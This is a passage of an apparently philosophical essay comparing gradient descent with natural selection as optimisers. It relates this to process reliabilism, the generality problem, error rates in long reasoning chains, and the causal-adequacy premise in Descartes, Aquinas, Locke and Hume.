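# Whether gradient-based optimisation can produce reliable reasoning, and what the causal-adequacy premise implies

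## How gradient descent and natural selection build systems without understanding them

Engineers train almost all modern AI systems with gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by a small step in the direction that most reduces the model's measured error. Natural selection adapts living things to their surroundings because some variants leave more offspring than others. Neither process understands anything, yet gradient descent has produced language models that solve mathematical problems and write working programs, and natural selection has produced human beings, who can reason. An old principle in philosophy, the causal-adequacy premise, holds that a cause must have, in some form, whatever it gives its effect. On a straightforward reading, this means that a process with no grasp of reasons can never produce a system that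 reasons reliably. So either the premise is wrong, this reading of it is wrong, or these systems do not really reason. Choosing between these options requires some knowledge of how the two processes work, step by step.

### Error, slope, step

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers, and its parameters determine which outputs go with which inputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the number on. One unit does very little, but a large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Before training, engineers set them more or less at random, so the output is gibberish.

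To train the network, engineers need a training objective, a quantity that training lowers (a loss) or raises (a reward). For a loss, the computer runs the network on cases with known answers and measures the error. It then calculates the slope of the error for each parameter, meaning how fast the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. For one parameter w, the rule is new w = old w − step size × slope.

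The smallest possible case has one parameter and one data point. The network multiplies its input by w, the input is 2, and the right answer is 6. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8w − 24. Gradient descent starting at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 proceeds as follows.

| w | Error | Slope | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | −24 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | 1.44 | −4.8 | 2.88 |
| 2.88 | 0.0576 | −0.96 | 2.976 |
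| 2.976 | 0.0023 | −0.192 | 2.9952 |

Each step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3, but nothing in the procedure represents 3 as a goal. At w = 2.4, the calculation gives the direction in which the error falls and how steeply it falls there, but not where the fall will end. The 2 and the 6 do together determine the 3, and the corresponding point about human text comes up again in the discussion of where a trained model's ability comes from. The rule is also easy to break. With a step size of 0.25, w jumps from 0 to 6 and back forever.

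Engineers train large networks by the same rule. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for all the parameters in a single backward pass through the network. Engineers usually estimate these slopes from a small random batch at each step rather than from all the data, which makes the estimates noisy. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. The error surface of a large network is not a simple bowl, so the procedure can end up at settings that no small step improves, even if much better ones exist elsewhere.

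### The stages of training a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. If that token is "Paris", the loss is about 0.69 when the network gave it a probability of one half, and about 0.11 when it gave nine tenths. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over a vast amount of text, and the loss has no separate term for grammar, geography or logic.

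A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully. Engineers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and the engineers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

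The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model receives a reward when an automatic check, such as a known answer or a proof checker, accepts its output. The model writes several attempts at a problem, typically with a chain of thought (the intermediate steps before the answer). If two attempts out of eight pass, and a pass counts 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. A common scheme subtracts this average from each score, so passing attempts get a weight of +0.75 and failing ones −0.25. The update then makes every token in the passing attempts more probable and every token in the failing attempts less probable. In the simplest version, the check applies only to the final answer. It is a separate question whether this objective rewards truth or only something that usually accompanies it.

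Unlike pretraining, this last stage works by producing variants and strengthening the ones that succeed, which is already quite close to natural selection. It has to work this way because a proof checker's verdict is only yes or no, so it has no gradient to follow.

### Natural selection as an optimiser

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) sets out the three conditions to which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection: individuals vary in their traits, offspring inherit those traits, and survival and reproduction differ according to them. None of these conditions requires carbon or genes.

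*Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, by Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, illustrates the third condition with an imagined species of bird whose young must identify a series of predators. Each failure carries a fixed chance of death. If that chance is one in ten, a bird that fails five times survives childhood with probability 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and a bird that fails twice survives with probability 0.81. If the survivors have equally many chicks and pass on their abilities, the better lineage grows about 24-fold relative to the other over ten generations. Neither the birds nor anyone else needs to aim at this result.

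Survival chances multiply, so their logarithms add, and log fitness in this model is the number of failures times a negative constant, plus a term for the number of chicks. Log fitness is therefore the natural counterpart of an error score with the sign reversed, and selection tends to raise it much as gradient descent lowers a loss. Several authors have claimed that the resemblance is exact.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest derivation. The method takes a single copy of a network and gives all its parameters small random nudges, of typical size σ. If the error does not rise, the nudge is kept. If the error rises by ΔU, the nudge is kept only with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is. The method never computes a slope, but it keeps every downhill nudge and rejects some uphill ones,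 and it rejects more of them where the slope is steeper. The average movement is therefore downhill and proportional to the slope. In the limit of tiny nudges, this is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise. In the one-parameter example above, with σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the average move from w = 0 is only 0.0012 per attempt, against random nudges of about 0.01, so w moves erratically towards 3 and then fluctuates around it. In simulations, the correspondence was still visible for nudges of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

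This is hardly biology, though. The acceptance rule and the "temperature" behind β come from statistical physics, and Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the result "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists. His own derivation starts from a population. Mutations average out to zero, so the mean genotype changes from one generation to the next by the covariance between genotype and relative fitness, which is a standard result known as the Price equation. That covariance equals the variance of the population times the slope of relative fitness on genotype. When the population is tightly clustered, this slope becomes the gradient of log fitness. Hence:

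new mean = old mean + variance × gradient of log fitness.

The variance acts as the step size. A lineage that starts from one individual has no variance, so it does not move in the first generation. Mutation then adds μ² of variance per generation, so the lineage accelerates, moving by μ² times the gradient, then 2μ² times, and so on. Eventually it spreads too widely for the approximation to hold, so Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of it. The mean of that part usually differs slightly from the mean of the whole, and this random difference supplies the noise term. He concludes that a lineage tracked this way is formally equivalent to noisy stochastic gradient ascent on log fitness.

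The derivation needs a good deal of simplification:

- genotypes are continuous quantities;
- reproduction is asexual, with no mixing of genes;
- mutations are random and equally likely in every direction;
- an individual's fitness does not depend on what the rest of the population is like;
- the tracked group is small in spread compared with the scale on which fitness curves.

Real DNA is discrete, but Grimmer points out that quantitative genetics has long treated traits as continuous, and that Lande's equation, one of the field's standard tools, already has the form of gradient ascent. The other assumptions are harder to defend as descriptions of animals.

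Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, takes a broader approach. He writes every update as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is a force, usually the slope of performance, M is a matrix that rescales it, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and Adam (a widely used refinement of stochastic gradient descent) all fit this form, with different choices for the terms. Frank grants that the law is at first "simply a notational partition of change" and says its value lies in unifying separate fields. Grimmer objects that it divides algorithms into parts without showing which algorithms an evolving population could carry out. He argues that a population could not carry out Adam unless the algorithm was altered somewhat.

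### Do the assumptions empty the claim?

An obvious objection to all of these results is that they follow almost directly from their assumptions. If mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, only the slope of fitness distinguishes one direction from another in the model, so any process that tends to keep the fitter variants will move up that slope on average. By that standard, nearly every local search is gradient ascent, and calling a process "equivalent" to it is not very informative.

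The details also differ in ways that can matter. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from which training cases are in the batch, so parameters that affect the same cases tend to change together. In the model of Whitelam and colleagues, each parameter's random change is independent of the others. If selection in that model eliminates every harmful change, the average step is the same length on steep and shallow slopes, whereas the step in plain gradient descent shrinks as the slope does. Real populations also split into species, exchange genes through sex, and keep changing the conditions they face.

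Grimmer can answer part of this objection. Fitness in his model may change from one generation to the next, which has much the same effect as a fresh batch of data, and a lineage may vary more in some directions than in others. But one of his own examples shows that the equivalence is narrow. In it, fitness is a maze with flat corridors and deadly walls. The slope in a corridor is zero, so a small lineage without noise never moves. The population still gets out, because mutation spreads it along the corridors until some members reach the exit. Only a large collection of noisy lineages, weighted by their fitness, reproduces what the population does.

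Comparing gradient descent with natural selection has suggested at least one specific connection. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic use a model from population genetics to derive a limit equivalence between evolutionary algorithms and stochastic gradient descent. They use this equivalence to connect stochastic gradient descent's tendency to find broad, flat regions of low error with biologists' earlier finding that high mutation rates in digital organisms favour robust genotypes over those on sharp fitness peaks.

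How much this dispute matters depends on how the equivalence is used. Applying a particular finding about trained networks to animals, or the reverse, requires the details to match, and there the objection seems strong. The puzzle about understanding requires only that both processes respond to local differences in a score and contain no representation of the solution they are approaching, which is true whether or not a theorem proves them equivalent.

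### Two differences that matter later

Selection changes a brain only indirectly, through a genome. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Everything that selection "learned" about building a brain had to fit in that space. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, at every batch. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up roughly a thousand times as much space as the genome. Storage is a poor measure of what a system has learned, so the ratio should not carry much weight, but the direction of the difference is clear enough. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from it that selection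 favours compact, simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, while gradient descent can accumulate enormous numbers of specific patterns. They also point out that selection can try out whole new ways of constructing an organism, while gradient descent only fills in an architecture that engineers fixed beforehand.

The genome also leaves a lot for the animal to learn after birth. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says in an answer to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question posted by CuriousApe11 (2023), that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm that then runs within a lifetime. He notes that another school, which includes Steven Pinker, gives such learning a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, training a network resembles a childhood at least as much as it resembles evolution. Grimmer also compares one training run to one life, and evolution to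 an outer loop that improves the starting parameters and the learning rule from run to run. In ordinary practice that outer loop is largely missing, because engineers write the learning rule themselves.

The engineers also choose the training objective, whereas nobody chose the objective of natural selection. Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, which satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions even though people decide which animals reproduce. He is arguing against Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks that competition between companies and between armies already exposes AI systems to natural selection proper. Boudry agrees that the conditions hold but denies that the selection is blind, since developers, customers and regulators still decide which systems survive. His argument concerns selfishness in AI systems, but the distinction between blind and guided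 selection applies equally to reasoning. People who understand a great deal are among the causes of a trained model, but they need not understand the solutions it finds. An engineer can reward a model for proofs that a proof checker accepts without knowing a proof of any of the theorems.

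## What it means for reasoning to be reliable

When a proof checker accepts a model's proof, it confirms that every line follows from earlier lines by the permitted rules. It doesn't show how often the model produces acceptable proofs, or whether anything in the model understands why the theorem holds. Arguments about machine reasoning tend not to distinguish these matters. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, complain that researchers often conflate strong benchmark performance with reasoning.

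Reliable output, a sound process and understanding are distinct properties. A system has reliable output if it reaches true conclusions on a high share of problems within a stated range. It has a sound process if its steps lead from true premises to true, or at least probable, conclusions. It has understanding if it grasps why the conclusion follows. Reliability can be defined without settling whether inference requires understanding, which is a question about what counts as reasoning.

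### Process reliabilism

The standard philosophical treatment of reliability goes back to Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to explain why people count some beliefs as justified, without using words such as "evidence" that already assume the idea of justification. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to error much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view known as process reliabilism. The believer need not know that the process is reliable. Someone who has forgotten the compelling evidence they once had can still hold a justified belief.

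Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability, but he did not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. He also left open whether a process's "tendency" to produce truths means its actual success rate or the rate it would have in other realistic situations. Counting a machine's correct answers on a test of 100 problems gives its actual success rate on that test, but anyone who plans to use the machine needs to know how often it would succeed in other situations.

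Even perfect logic will often yield falsehoods when the premises are false. Goldman therefore requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that a sufficient share of its conclusions are true when its premises are. A conclusion reached this way is justified if the premises were also justified. A language model that reasons correctly from a false statement in the question can meet this condition and still give a wrong answer, so a test that scores only final answers doesn't distinguish faulty reasoning from false premises.

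Reliability is also weaker than truth-tracking, which requires that the conclusion would have differed had the facts differed. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that a thermostat keeps at 20 is always right, but it would still read 20 if the heating broke. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, distinguishes two relevant conditions that philosophers have proposed. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not hold it in the most similar situations where it is false. It is safe if it is true in the most similar situations where the believer still holds it. The stuck thermometer fails the sensitivity condition but meets the safety condition if the heating is dependable enough. Sensitivity is hard to apply to mathematics, since a true theorem could not have been false. A workable substitute is to change the question slightly and see whether the answer changes as it should.

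### Which process, over which problems?

A success rate belongs to a type of process, and the process that produces any single belief falls under many types. Goldman himself saw that if a type is described so narrowly that the process happens only once, its actual success rate must be either 100% or zero. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection in 1998, and it is now known as the generality problem. In their example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. The process he used can be described as perception, as vision, or as visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each of these types may have a different error rate, and it is unclear which one determines whether his belief is justified.

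The same thing happens with any score for a model. Suppose a model correctly answers 891 of 900 short arithmetic problems and 40 of 100 long ones. Its success rate is 93% overall and 40% on the long problems. Both figures are correct, but a user with a long problem who relies on the 93% will be badly misled. The overall figure also depends on the mixture of problems the tester chooses. With equal numbers of short and long problems, the same model would score about 70%.

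One of several reliabilist replies is to classify ways of forming beliefs as ordinary people do. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people naming objects agree strongly on words of middling generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador", and Erik Olsson suggests that people classify ways of forming beliefs similarly. This might identify Smith's process, since most people would say he is using his eyesight, but people have no settled everyday vocabulary for what happens inside a neural network. Jack Lyons instead identifies the process with the complete algorithm behind the belief, plus the conditions that affect it in a lawlike way, such as lighting. His approach suits machines better in principle, but it requires knowing which algorithm a trained network carries out.

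Goldman's later answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is less strict. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots at the gym, he can conclude that she has a reliable technique without being able to describe it. This seems right, though what he has learned applies to shots like the ones he watched and doesn't support a prediction about shots from the halfway line. The generality problem may still be serious for a theory of justification. A usable answer for measurement is to state the range of problems, preferring the narrowest range that contains the case at hand and still has enough tests to give a stable estimate.

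### Cases that separate the three properties

The table gives the natural first verdict on five cases. Some of these verdicts are controversial.

| Case | Reliable output | Sound process | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, within its digits | Yes | No |
| Machine that looks up every reply | Yes, for stored inputs | No | No |
| Clairvoyant with no idea of his gift | Yes | Unspecified | No |
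| Swampman | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Proof with two cancelling errors | True conclusion | No | No |

The calculator is the easiest case. Its circuits follow rules of arithmetic that preserve truth, and nobody thinks it understands why they do. Its reliability does have limits, since many cheap models with eight-digit displays give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3. The engineers who designed the circuits have the understanding that the calculator lacks, but this explains where its reliability came from and gives no reason to deny that it is reliable.

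Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in the internal processing that makes behaviour intelligent or unintelligent. His example is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of limited length and looks each one up. An arithmetical version would be a table with the sum of every pair of numbers up to eight digits long. It would need about 10¹⁶ entries, and within that range its answers would match those of a perfect adding machine. For nine-digit numbers, the adding machine's rule for carrying would still work, given a bigger display, but the table would have no entries. The process therefore matters even to someone who cares only about output, because it affects what happens on untested problems.

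*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows this. The dispute is about intelligence, and on either view the table remains reliable for the inputs it covers.

Laurence BonJour raises a different difficulty with the example of Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches about distant events are always right. Norman has never checked his hunches and has no evidence for or against having such a power. One morning he has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour argues that this belief is unjustified whether or not Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If he does think so, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should drop the belief.

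This is a strong objection to the claim that reliability is enough for justification, but it takes Norman's reliability for granted. He lacks a reason of his own to trust the hunch. Goldman replied in 1986 that an adult in Norman's position does have counterevidence, since a real clairvoyant would by now have noticed many confirmed hunches. Beddor tests the reply on a clairvoyant baby, who has had no time to notice any, and he is inclined to call the baby's belief justified. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) also appeals to counterevidence, after rejecting several other reliabilist replies. The approach is plausible, but it needs an account of counterevidence that does not itself rely on the notion of justification, and Beddor finds serious problems in Goldman's attempt to supply one. In any case, an engineer with a good set of test results is better placed than Norman,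 because she has reasons to trust a model's answers even if the model has none.

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment describes a reasoner with no history. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the matter of a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. Since the duplicate's brain is in the same state and obeys the same physical laws, it does sums as accurately as he did, and by the same steps. Davidson denied that it has thoughts or means anything by its words, because it never learned them from contact with the things they stand for. If he was right, Swampman has no beliefs for Goldman's theory to assess. But a bystander who reads "7 + 5 = 12" in its notebook still reads something true, and can count how often the sums there are correct.

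A proof whose errors cancel can reach a true conclusion by an unsound process. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is the average of the first and last multiplied by how many numbers there are, which gives n(n + 1)/2. A student who believes that the list starts at 0 and ends at n + 1, but who still counts n numbers, also gets an average of (n + 1)/2 and so arrives at the correct formula from two false premises. Goldman gives a similar example, in which Nelson's belief in a complex mathematical truth is unjustified because it comes from "utterly confused reasoning".

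The student's case is stranger than Nelson's because the student's errors cancel for every n. Starting one place early and finishing one place late leaves the average of any evenly spaced list unchanged, so his habit is a perfectly reliable way to add such lists. A test containing only sums would never reveal the fault, but if he used his list to multiply the numbers from 1 to 10, he would get 0 instead of 3,628,800.

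Sound reasoning has to be more than rule-governed. Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning as exact rule application and hold that its validity does not depend on which rules the reasoner selects. By that standard, a student who applies a false rule exactly is reasoning validly. Lawrence and Maasch treat soundness separately, which is consistent, but validity in their sense does not by itself ensure that a conclusion is true.

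### What happens over a hundred steps

For a long argument to be as reliable as a short one, each of its steps must be far more reliable. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors occur independently, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Goldman noted in a footnote that a series of fairly reliable processes can be extremely unreliable overall, even though his principles would still count the final belief as justified. He answered that the ordinary notion of justification took shape before anyone recognised this kind of problem. That is a fair defence of an analysis of the ordinary notion, but it doesn't help someone who needs the hundredth step to be right.

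A checker changes the picture. Suppose that it catches 90% of errors and rejects no correct step, and that the reasoner retries every rejected step. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- a correct step, which the checker accepts (probability 0.99);
- a wrong step that the checker catches (0.009);
- a wrong step that gets through (0.001).

When the reasoner catches an error, it tries the step again. If each attempt has a 0.99 probability of being correct and a 0.001 probability of containing an uncaught error, the step it finally accepts is correct with probability 0.99/(0.99 + 0.001), or about 0.999. A chain of 100 such steps is then entirely correct about 90% of the time.

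| Steps | All correct, no checker | All correct, with checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% |

So this checker allows chains about ten times as long for the same risk, and requires roughly one extra attempt per hundred steps. Missing errors harms reliability more than rejecting correct steps does. If the checker also rejected half of all correct steps at random, a chain of 100 would still succeed 82% of the time, though it would take about twice as many attempts.

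The calculation assumes that a retry can produce a different result. If the reasoner makes the same mistake on a given step every time, the first caught error stops the chain. Only about 40% of chains would then finish, although 90% of those would be correct. The checker would still replace most wrong answers with no answer, which is often useful.

Independence between steps also matters, and assuming it can be too pessimistic. Suppose per-step accuracy is 99.9% on the nine problems in ten that are easy and 90.9% on the tenth, which is hard. The average across all steps is still 99%, but about 81% of the 100-step chains would contain no error, against 37% if every problem were equally hard, because most of the errors fall in the few chains on hard problems. A per-step figure therefore needs a stated range of problems, just as an overall score does. The share of true conclusions may also be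 higher than the share of chains without errors, since a chain with an error can still reach a true conclusion, as the student's lucky formula shows.

*Gerekçelendirme ve Güvenilirlikçilik*, an article about Goldman's theory, argues that justification depends on evidence and on the reliability of the process that checks a belief, rather than the process that forms it. The arithmetic gives this some support, since adding a checker raises the same fallible reasoner's reliability from 37% to 90%. But Goldman's theory can probably accommodate this result, because generating and checking together are also a process, and that process is 90% reliable.

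### Whether it matters where the process came from

None of these calculations uses information about how the reasoner came to exist. A step that is right 99% of the time is equally reliable whether an engineer designed the reasoner, natural selection shaped it or lightning assembled it. Goldman calls his theory historical because it considers the history of the belief, meaning the perceptions, memories and inferences that led to it. He limits the relevant processes to events inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes the causes of the nervous system itself.

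A machine's origin can still be evidence of its reliability. Before any testing, a machine that a competent engineer built to add deserves more trust than one that came together by accident, but good tests can quickly outweigh this evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives the accidental machine a 1 in 10¹² chance of being able to add three-digit numbers, and otherwise expects it to produce random totals. There are 1,799 possible totals, so a machine answering at random would get ten sums in a row right less than once in 10³² trials. After ten correct answers, the sceptic should be almost certain that the machine can add three-digit numbers. Its origin is still evidence about whether it can add thirty-digit numbers, because a machine could add three-digit numbers correctly and fail on longer ones.

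Tests of reliability also need an independent standard. Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because her procedure could never have shown the gauge to be wrong. When a reasoner can check its faculties only by using them, evidence about how those faculties arose matters much more.

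Some philosophers go further and hold that justification, or a similar status, consists partly in having the right origin. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes proper-function reliabilism as requiring a purposeful fit between mind and world in addition to reliability. For Alvin Plantinga, a belief has warrant, the quality that turns true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it, only if the faculties behind it are working properly, in a suitable environment, according to a design plan successfully aimed at truth. Ruth Millikan explains functions by history. Roughly, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts were copied because they pumped blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Graham builds on her work and Larry Wright's in his theory of entitlement to believe. If functions are purely historical, Swampman's faculties have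 none when it first walks out of the swamp, so its beliefs lack the status that Davidson's had, even if they are equally accurate.

An origin condition has some appeal because it can explain what is wrong with Norman. Lyons compares him with an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance as an ordinary sense, and whose hunches seem justified. Beddor replies with the case of the alien's cousin, who was born without the sense but acquired a better version from radioactive waste an hour after birth. Beddor judges the cousin's beliefs equally justified, but grants that others may disagree and that the history of her species could still matter indirectly. The example seems to count more against a condition on the individual's history than against one on the species' history.

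A trained model might meet a condition of this sort. On Wright's definition, a thing has a function if it is there because of something it does. Gradient descent keeps parameter settings because they lower the loss, so their function would be to lower the loss. That amounts to reaching true conclusions only to the extent that the loss tracks the truth. Beddor adds that any such account should allow functions that come from a designer's intentions, as with a car's fuel gauge. A model that engineers trained to prove theorems could then have that function from its first day of use, unlike Swampman.

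## The causal-adequacy premise and its versions

A model can have the function of proving theorems and still be bad at it, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. The causal-adequacy premise concerns the ability rather than the function. If a cause must have whatever it gives its effect, a process without understanding cannot give a model understanding, however long it runs.

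### What Descartes and Aquinas claimed

René Descartes used the premise in his *Meditations* (1641) to argue that God exists. He found in his mind the idea of an infinite and perfect being, and asked where it could have come from. He thought it obvious that the "total and efficient cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself, because the thing can get its reality from nowhere else. (An efficient cause brings a thing about, as a builder brings about a house.) For example, a stone can come only from something that already contains everything that makes up a stone, and only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat can warm a cold object. He argued that, by the same rule, only God could be the source of his idea of God.

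Descartes ranked things by how much reality they have. God, an infinite substance, has the most. Finite substances, such as a stone or a human mind, have less, and modes, the states and properties of substances, have the least. His contemporary Thomas Hobbes asked him how one thing could be more of a thing than another. *Causal Principles, Degrees of Reality, and the Priority of the Infinite* (2020) lists the obscurity of Descartes's notions of reality among the usual objections to his proof.

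The ranking alone would let a mindless thing cause a mind. A stone and a mind are both finite substances, so neither has more reality than the other, and a stone has more reality than any single thought. Likewise, the computer that runs gradient descent has more reality than any ability of the model it produces. To rule out mindless causes, Descartes needs his stricter claim that whatever is in the effect must also be in the cause. He infers that because he is a thinking thing, his ultimate cause must think too.

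The stricter claim would be absurd if the cause always had to resemble the effect, so Descartes allowed two ways of containing a property. A thing has a property formally if it has it in the ordinary sense, and eminently if it lacks the property but has something greater that can take its place. An experienced cook may never have written down a recipe for onion soup, but she can produce one on request, so she has the recipe in something like the eminent sense. Descartes's own example was his mind, which he thought had no shape and did not move. He suggested that it could still contain shape and motion eminently, because they are only modes and a mind is a substance.

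Thomas Aquinas had drawn much the same distinction in the thirteenth century, in his *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 4, article 2). He argues there that any perfection in an effect must exist in its cause, either in the same form, as when a human being begets a human being, or in a higher one. His example of the higher form is the sun, which he thought contained a likeness of everything its power helped to generate. In a reply in that article, he adds that a living thing is more perfect than one that merely exists, because living things also exist, and that intelligent things both exist and live.

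This ordering makes the premise a threat to the claim that mindless processes can produce intelligence. A higher thing can contain a lower one eminently, but not the reverse. If intelligence is near the top of the ordering, rain and arithmetic cannot contain it in either sense. But eminent containment needs an independent test. If the only evidence that the sun contains frogs eminently is that it helps to produce them, then "the cause contains the effect" means only "the cause can produce the effect", and the premise rules out nothing.

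Descartes also defended the premise by appeal to the old maxim that nothing comes from nothing. If an effect had something that its cause lacked, he argued, the extra thing would have come from nothing. But an effect that has a property its cause lacks is different from one that has no cause at all, and whether a cause can produce a property it lacks is the point in dispute. Descartes replied that the only reason "nothing" cannot be a cause is that it does not contain what is in the effect. A simpler reason is that "nothing" does not exist, so it cannot cause anything.

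### Flies from sun, rain and earth

The Second Objections, written mainly by the friar and mathematician Marin Mersenne, appear with Descartes's answers in *Objections I and II, and Replies*. Mersenne and his colleagues offered an apparent counterexample to the causal-adequacy premise. Sun, rain and earth are not alive, yet they produce flies and plants. In their view, life is nobler than anything merely physical, so the effect has something that its cause lacks.

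Descartes gave two answers. The first was that animals lack reason and so have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. He regarded an animal as a complicated machine whose life consists in how its parts are arranged and work together. The second was that if animals do have some further perfection, they must have received it from elsewhere, and sun, rain and earth are not their complete cause. He added that it would be irrational to doubt the premise merely because one has not yet found the missing cause.

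Descartes's answer about machines allows that lifeless matter can produce a living thing, provided that life is only an arrangement of matter. Anyone who thinks that reasoning is also an arrangement, of parts and the steps they carry out, can say the same about a trained network. Descartes would have disagreed, because he held that no body can think. But he had a separate argument for that doctrine, which was that he could clearly conceive of his mind apart from his body. If that argument succeeds, no machine reasons, whatever caused it, but if it fails, his answer about machines seems to cover reasoning as well.

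Descartes's answer about missing causes turned out to be right about flies. In 1668 the Italian physician Francesco Redi found that maggots did not develop in meat when he kept flies away from it. Sun, rain and earth were not enough to produce flies, which also needed eggs. As a general defence, though, the answer makes the premise very hard to test, because whenever a cause seems to lack something its effect has, Descartes can say there is another cause still to find.

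Used like this, the premise cannot show that an observed effect is unreal. If a model does reason, the premise implies that the causes of its reasoning were adequate, and that anyone who lists only gradient descent has left something out. To conclude that the model doesn't reason, someone must first show that the list of causes is complete.

### Locke and Hume on getting thought from matter

John Locke made a similar claim about thought in particular. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), book IV, chapter x, he argues that something must always have existed, since something exists now and nothing can come from nothing. If there had been only matter and motion at first, he says, thought could never have begun. Thinking beings exist, so the eternal being must itself think. He finds it impossible to conceive that "bare incogitative Matter should produce a thinking intelligent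 Being". In his view, no matter how finely we divide matter or how we move the pieces, we get only smaller pieces that push one another about.

The weak point is the inference that something cannot happen because nobody can conceive of it. Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine in the 1640s, decades before the *Essay* appeared. No single gear in it can add, but together the gears add correctly. A person who had studied only single gears might well have found this inconceivable. The machine shows that studying parts one at a time is a poor way to find out what an arrangement of them can do, though it does not show that matter can think, since addition is much simpler than understanding.

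Elsewhere in the *Essay*, Locke allowed that God might have given suitably arranged matter the power of thought. But he denied that thought could begin in a world that initially contained no thinking being. A trained model does not come from such a world, since people designed its training and wrote much of the text it learned from. Locke's argument is therefore no reason to deny that the model thinks, although it also does not explain how people could pass thought on to a machine.

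David Hume rejected this way of arguing in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). "Any thing may produce any thing", he wrote, and he included reason and volition among his examples. He held this partly because he thought that one kind of thing causes another when the second regularly follows the first, which only experience can show. He also thought that only existence and non-existence are contraries, so no two existing things exclude each other as cause and effect. His *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) adds that people can't detect a cause's power just by inspecting it, because they would then be able to predict its effects without any experience. Someone who had never seen fire, for example, could not work out by thought alone that it burns.

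Many philosophers reject Hume's view that causation is only regular succession, but the objection to Descartes and Locke doesn't depend on it. The objection requires only that people learn by observation which causes can produce which effects, and that seems right. Hume's principle removes an obstacle to the claim that gradient descent produces reasoning, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. On his view a mindless process might equally well produce only noise, and we can find out which it produces only by experience.

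Experience can also establish limits, and some of them resemble the causal-adequacy premise. Energy is conserved, so a battery cannot deliver more than it holds, and physicists have found similar laws for momentum and electric charge. An effect gains exactly as much of these quantities as its causes lose, which is perhaps why the premise sounds so obvious. But nobody has found a conservation law for life, accuracy or understanding, and a teacher can explain a proof to thirty students without understanding it any less.

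### Three forms of the premise

Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by the premise. In the strong form, the immediate cause must have the same property as the effect. In the total-cause form, all the causes together must suffice for what is in the effect. The explanatory form is a rule for choosing explanations, under which an effect should be explained by a kind of cause already known to produce such effects. The one-parameter network from earlier, which must learn to multiply by 3 from the input 2 and the right answer 6, shows how much these forms differ.

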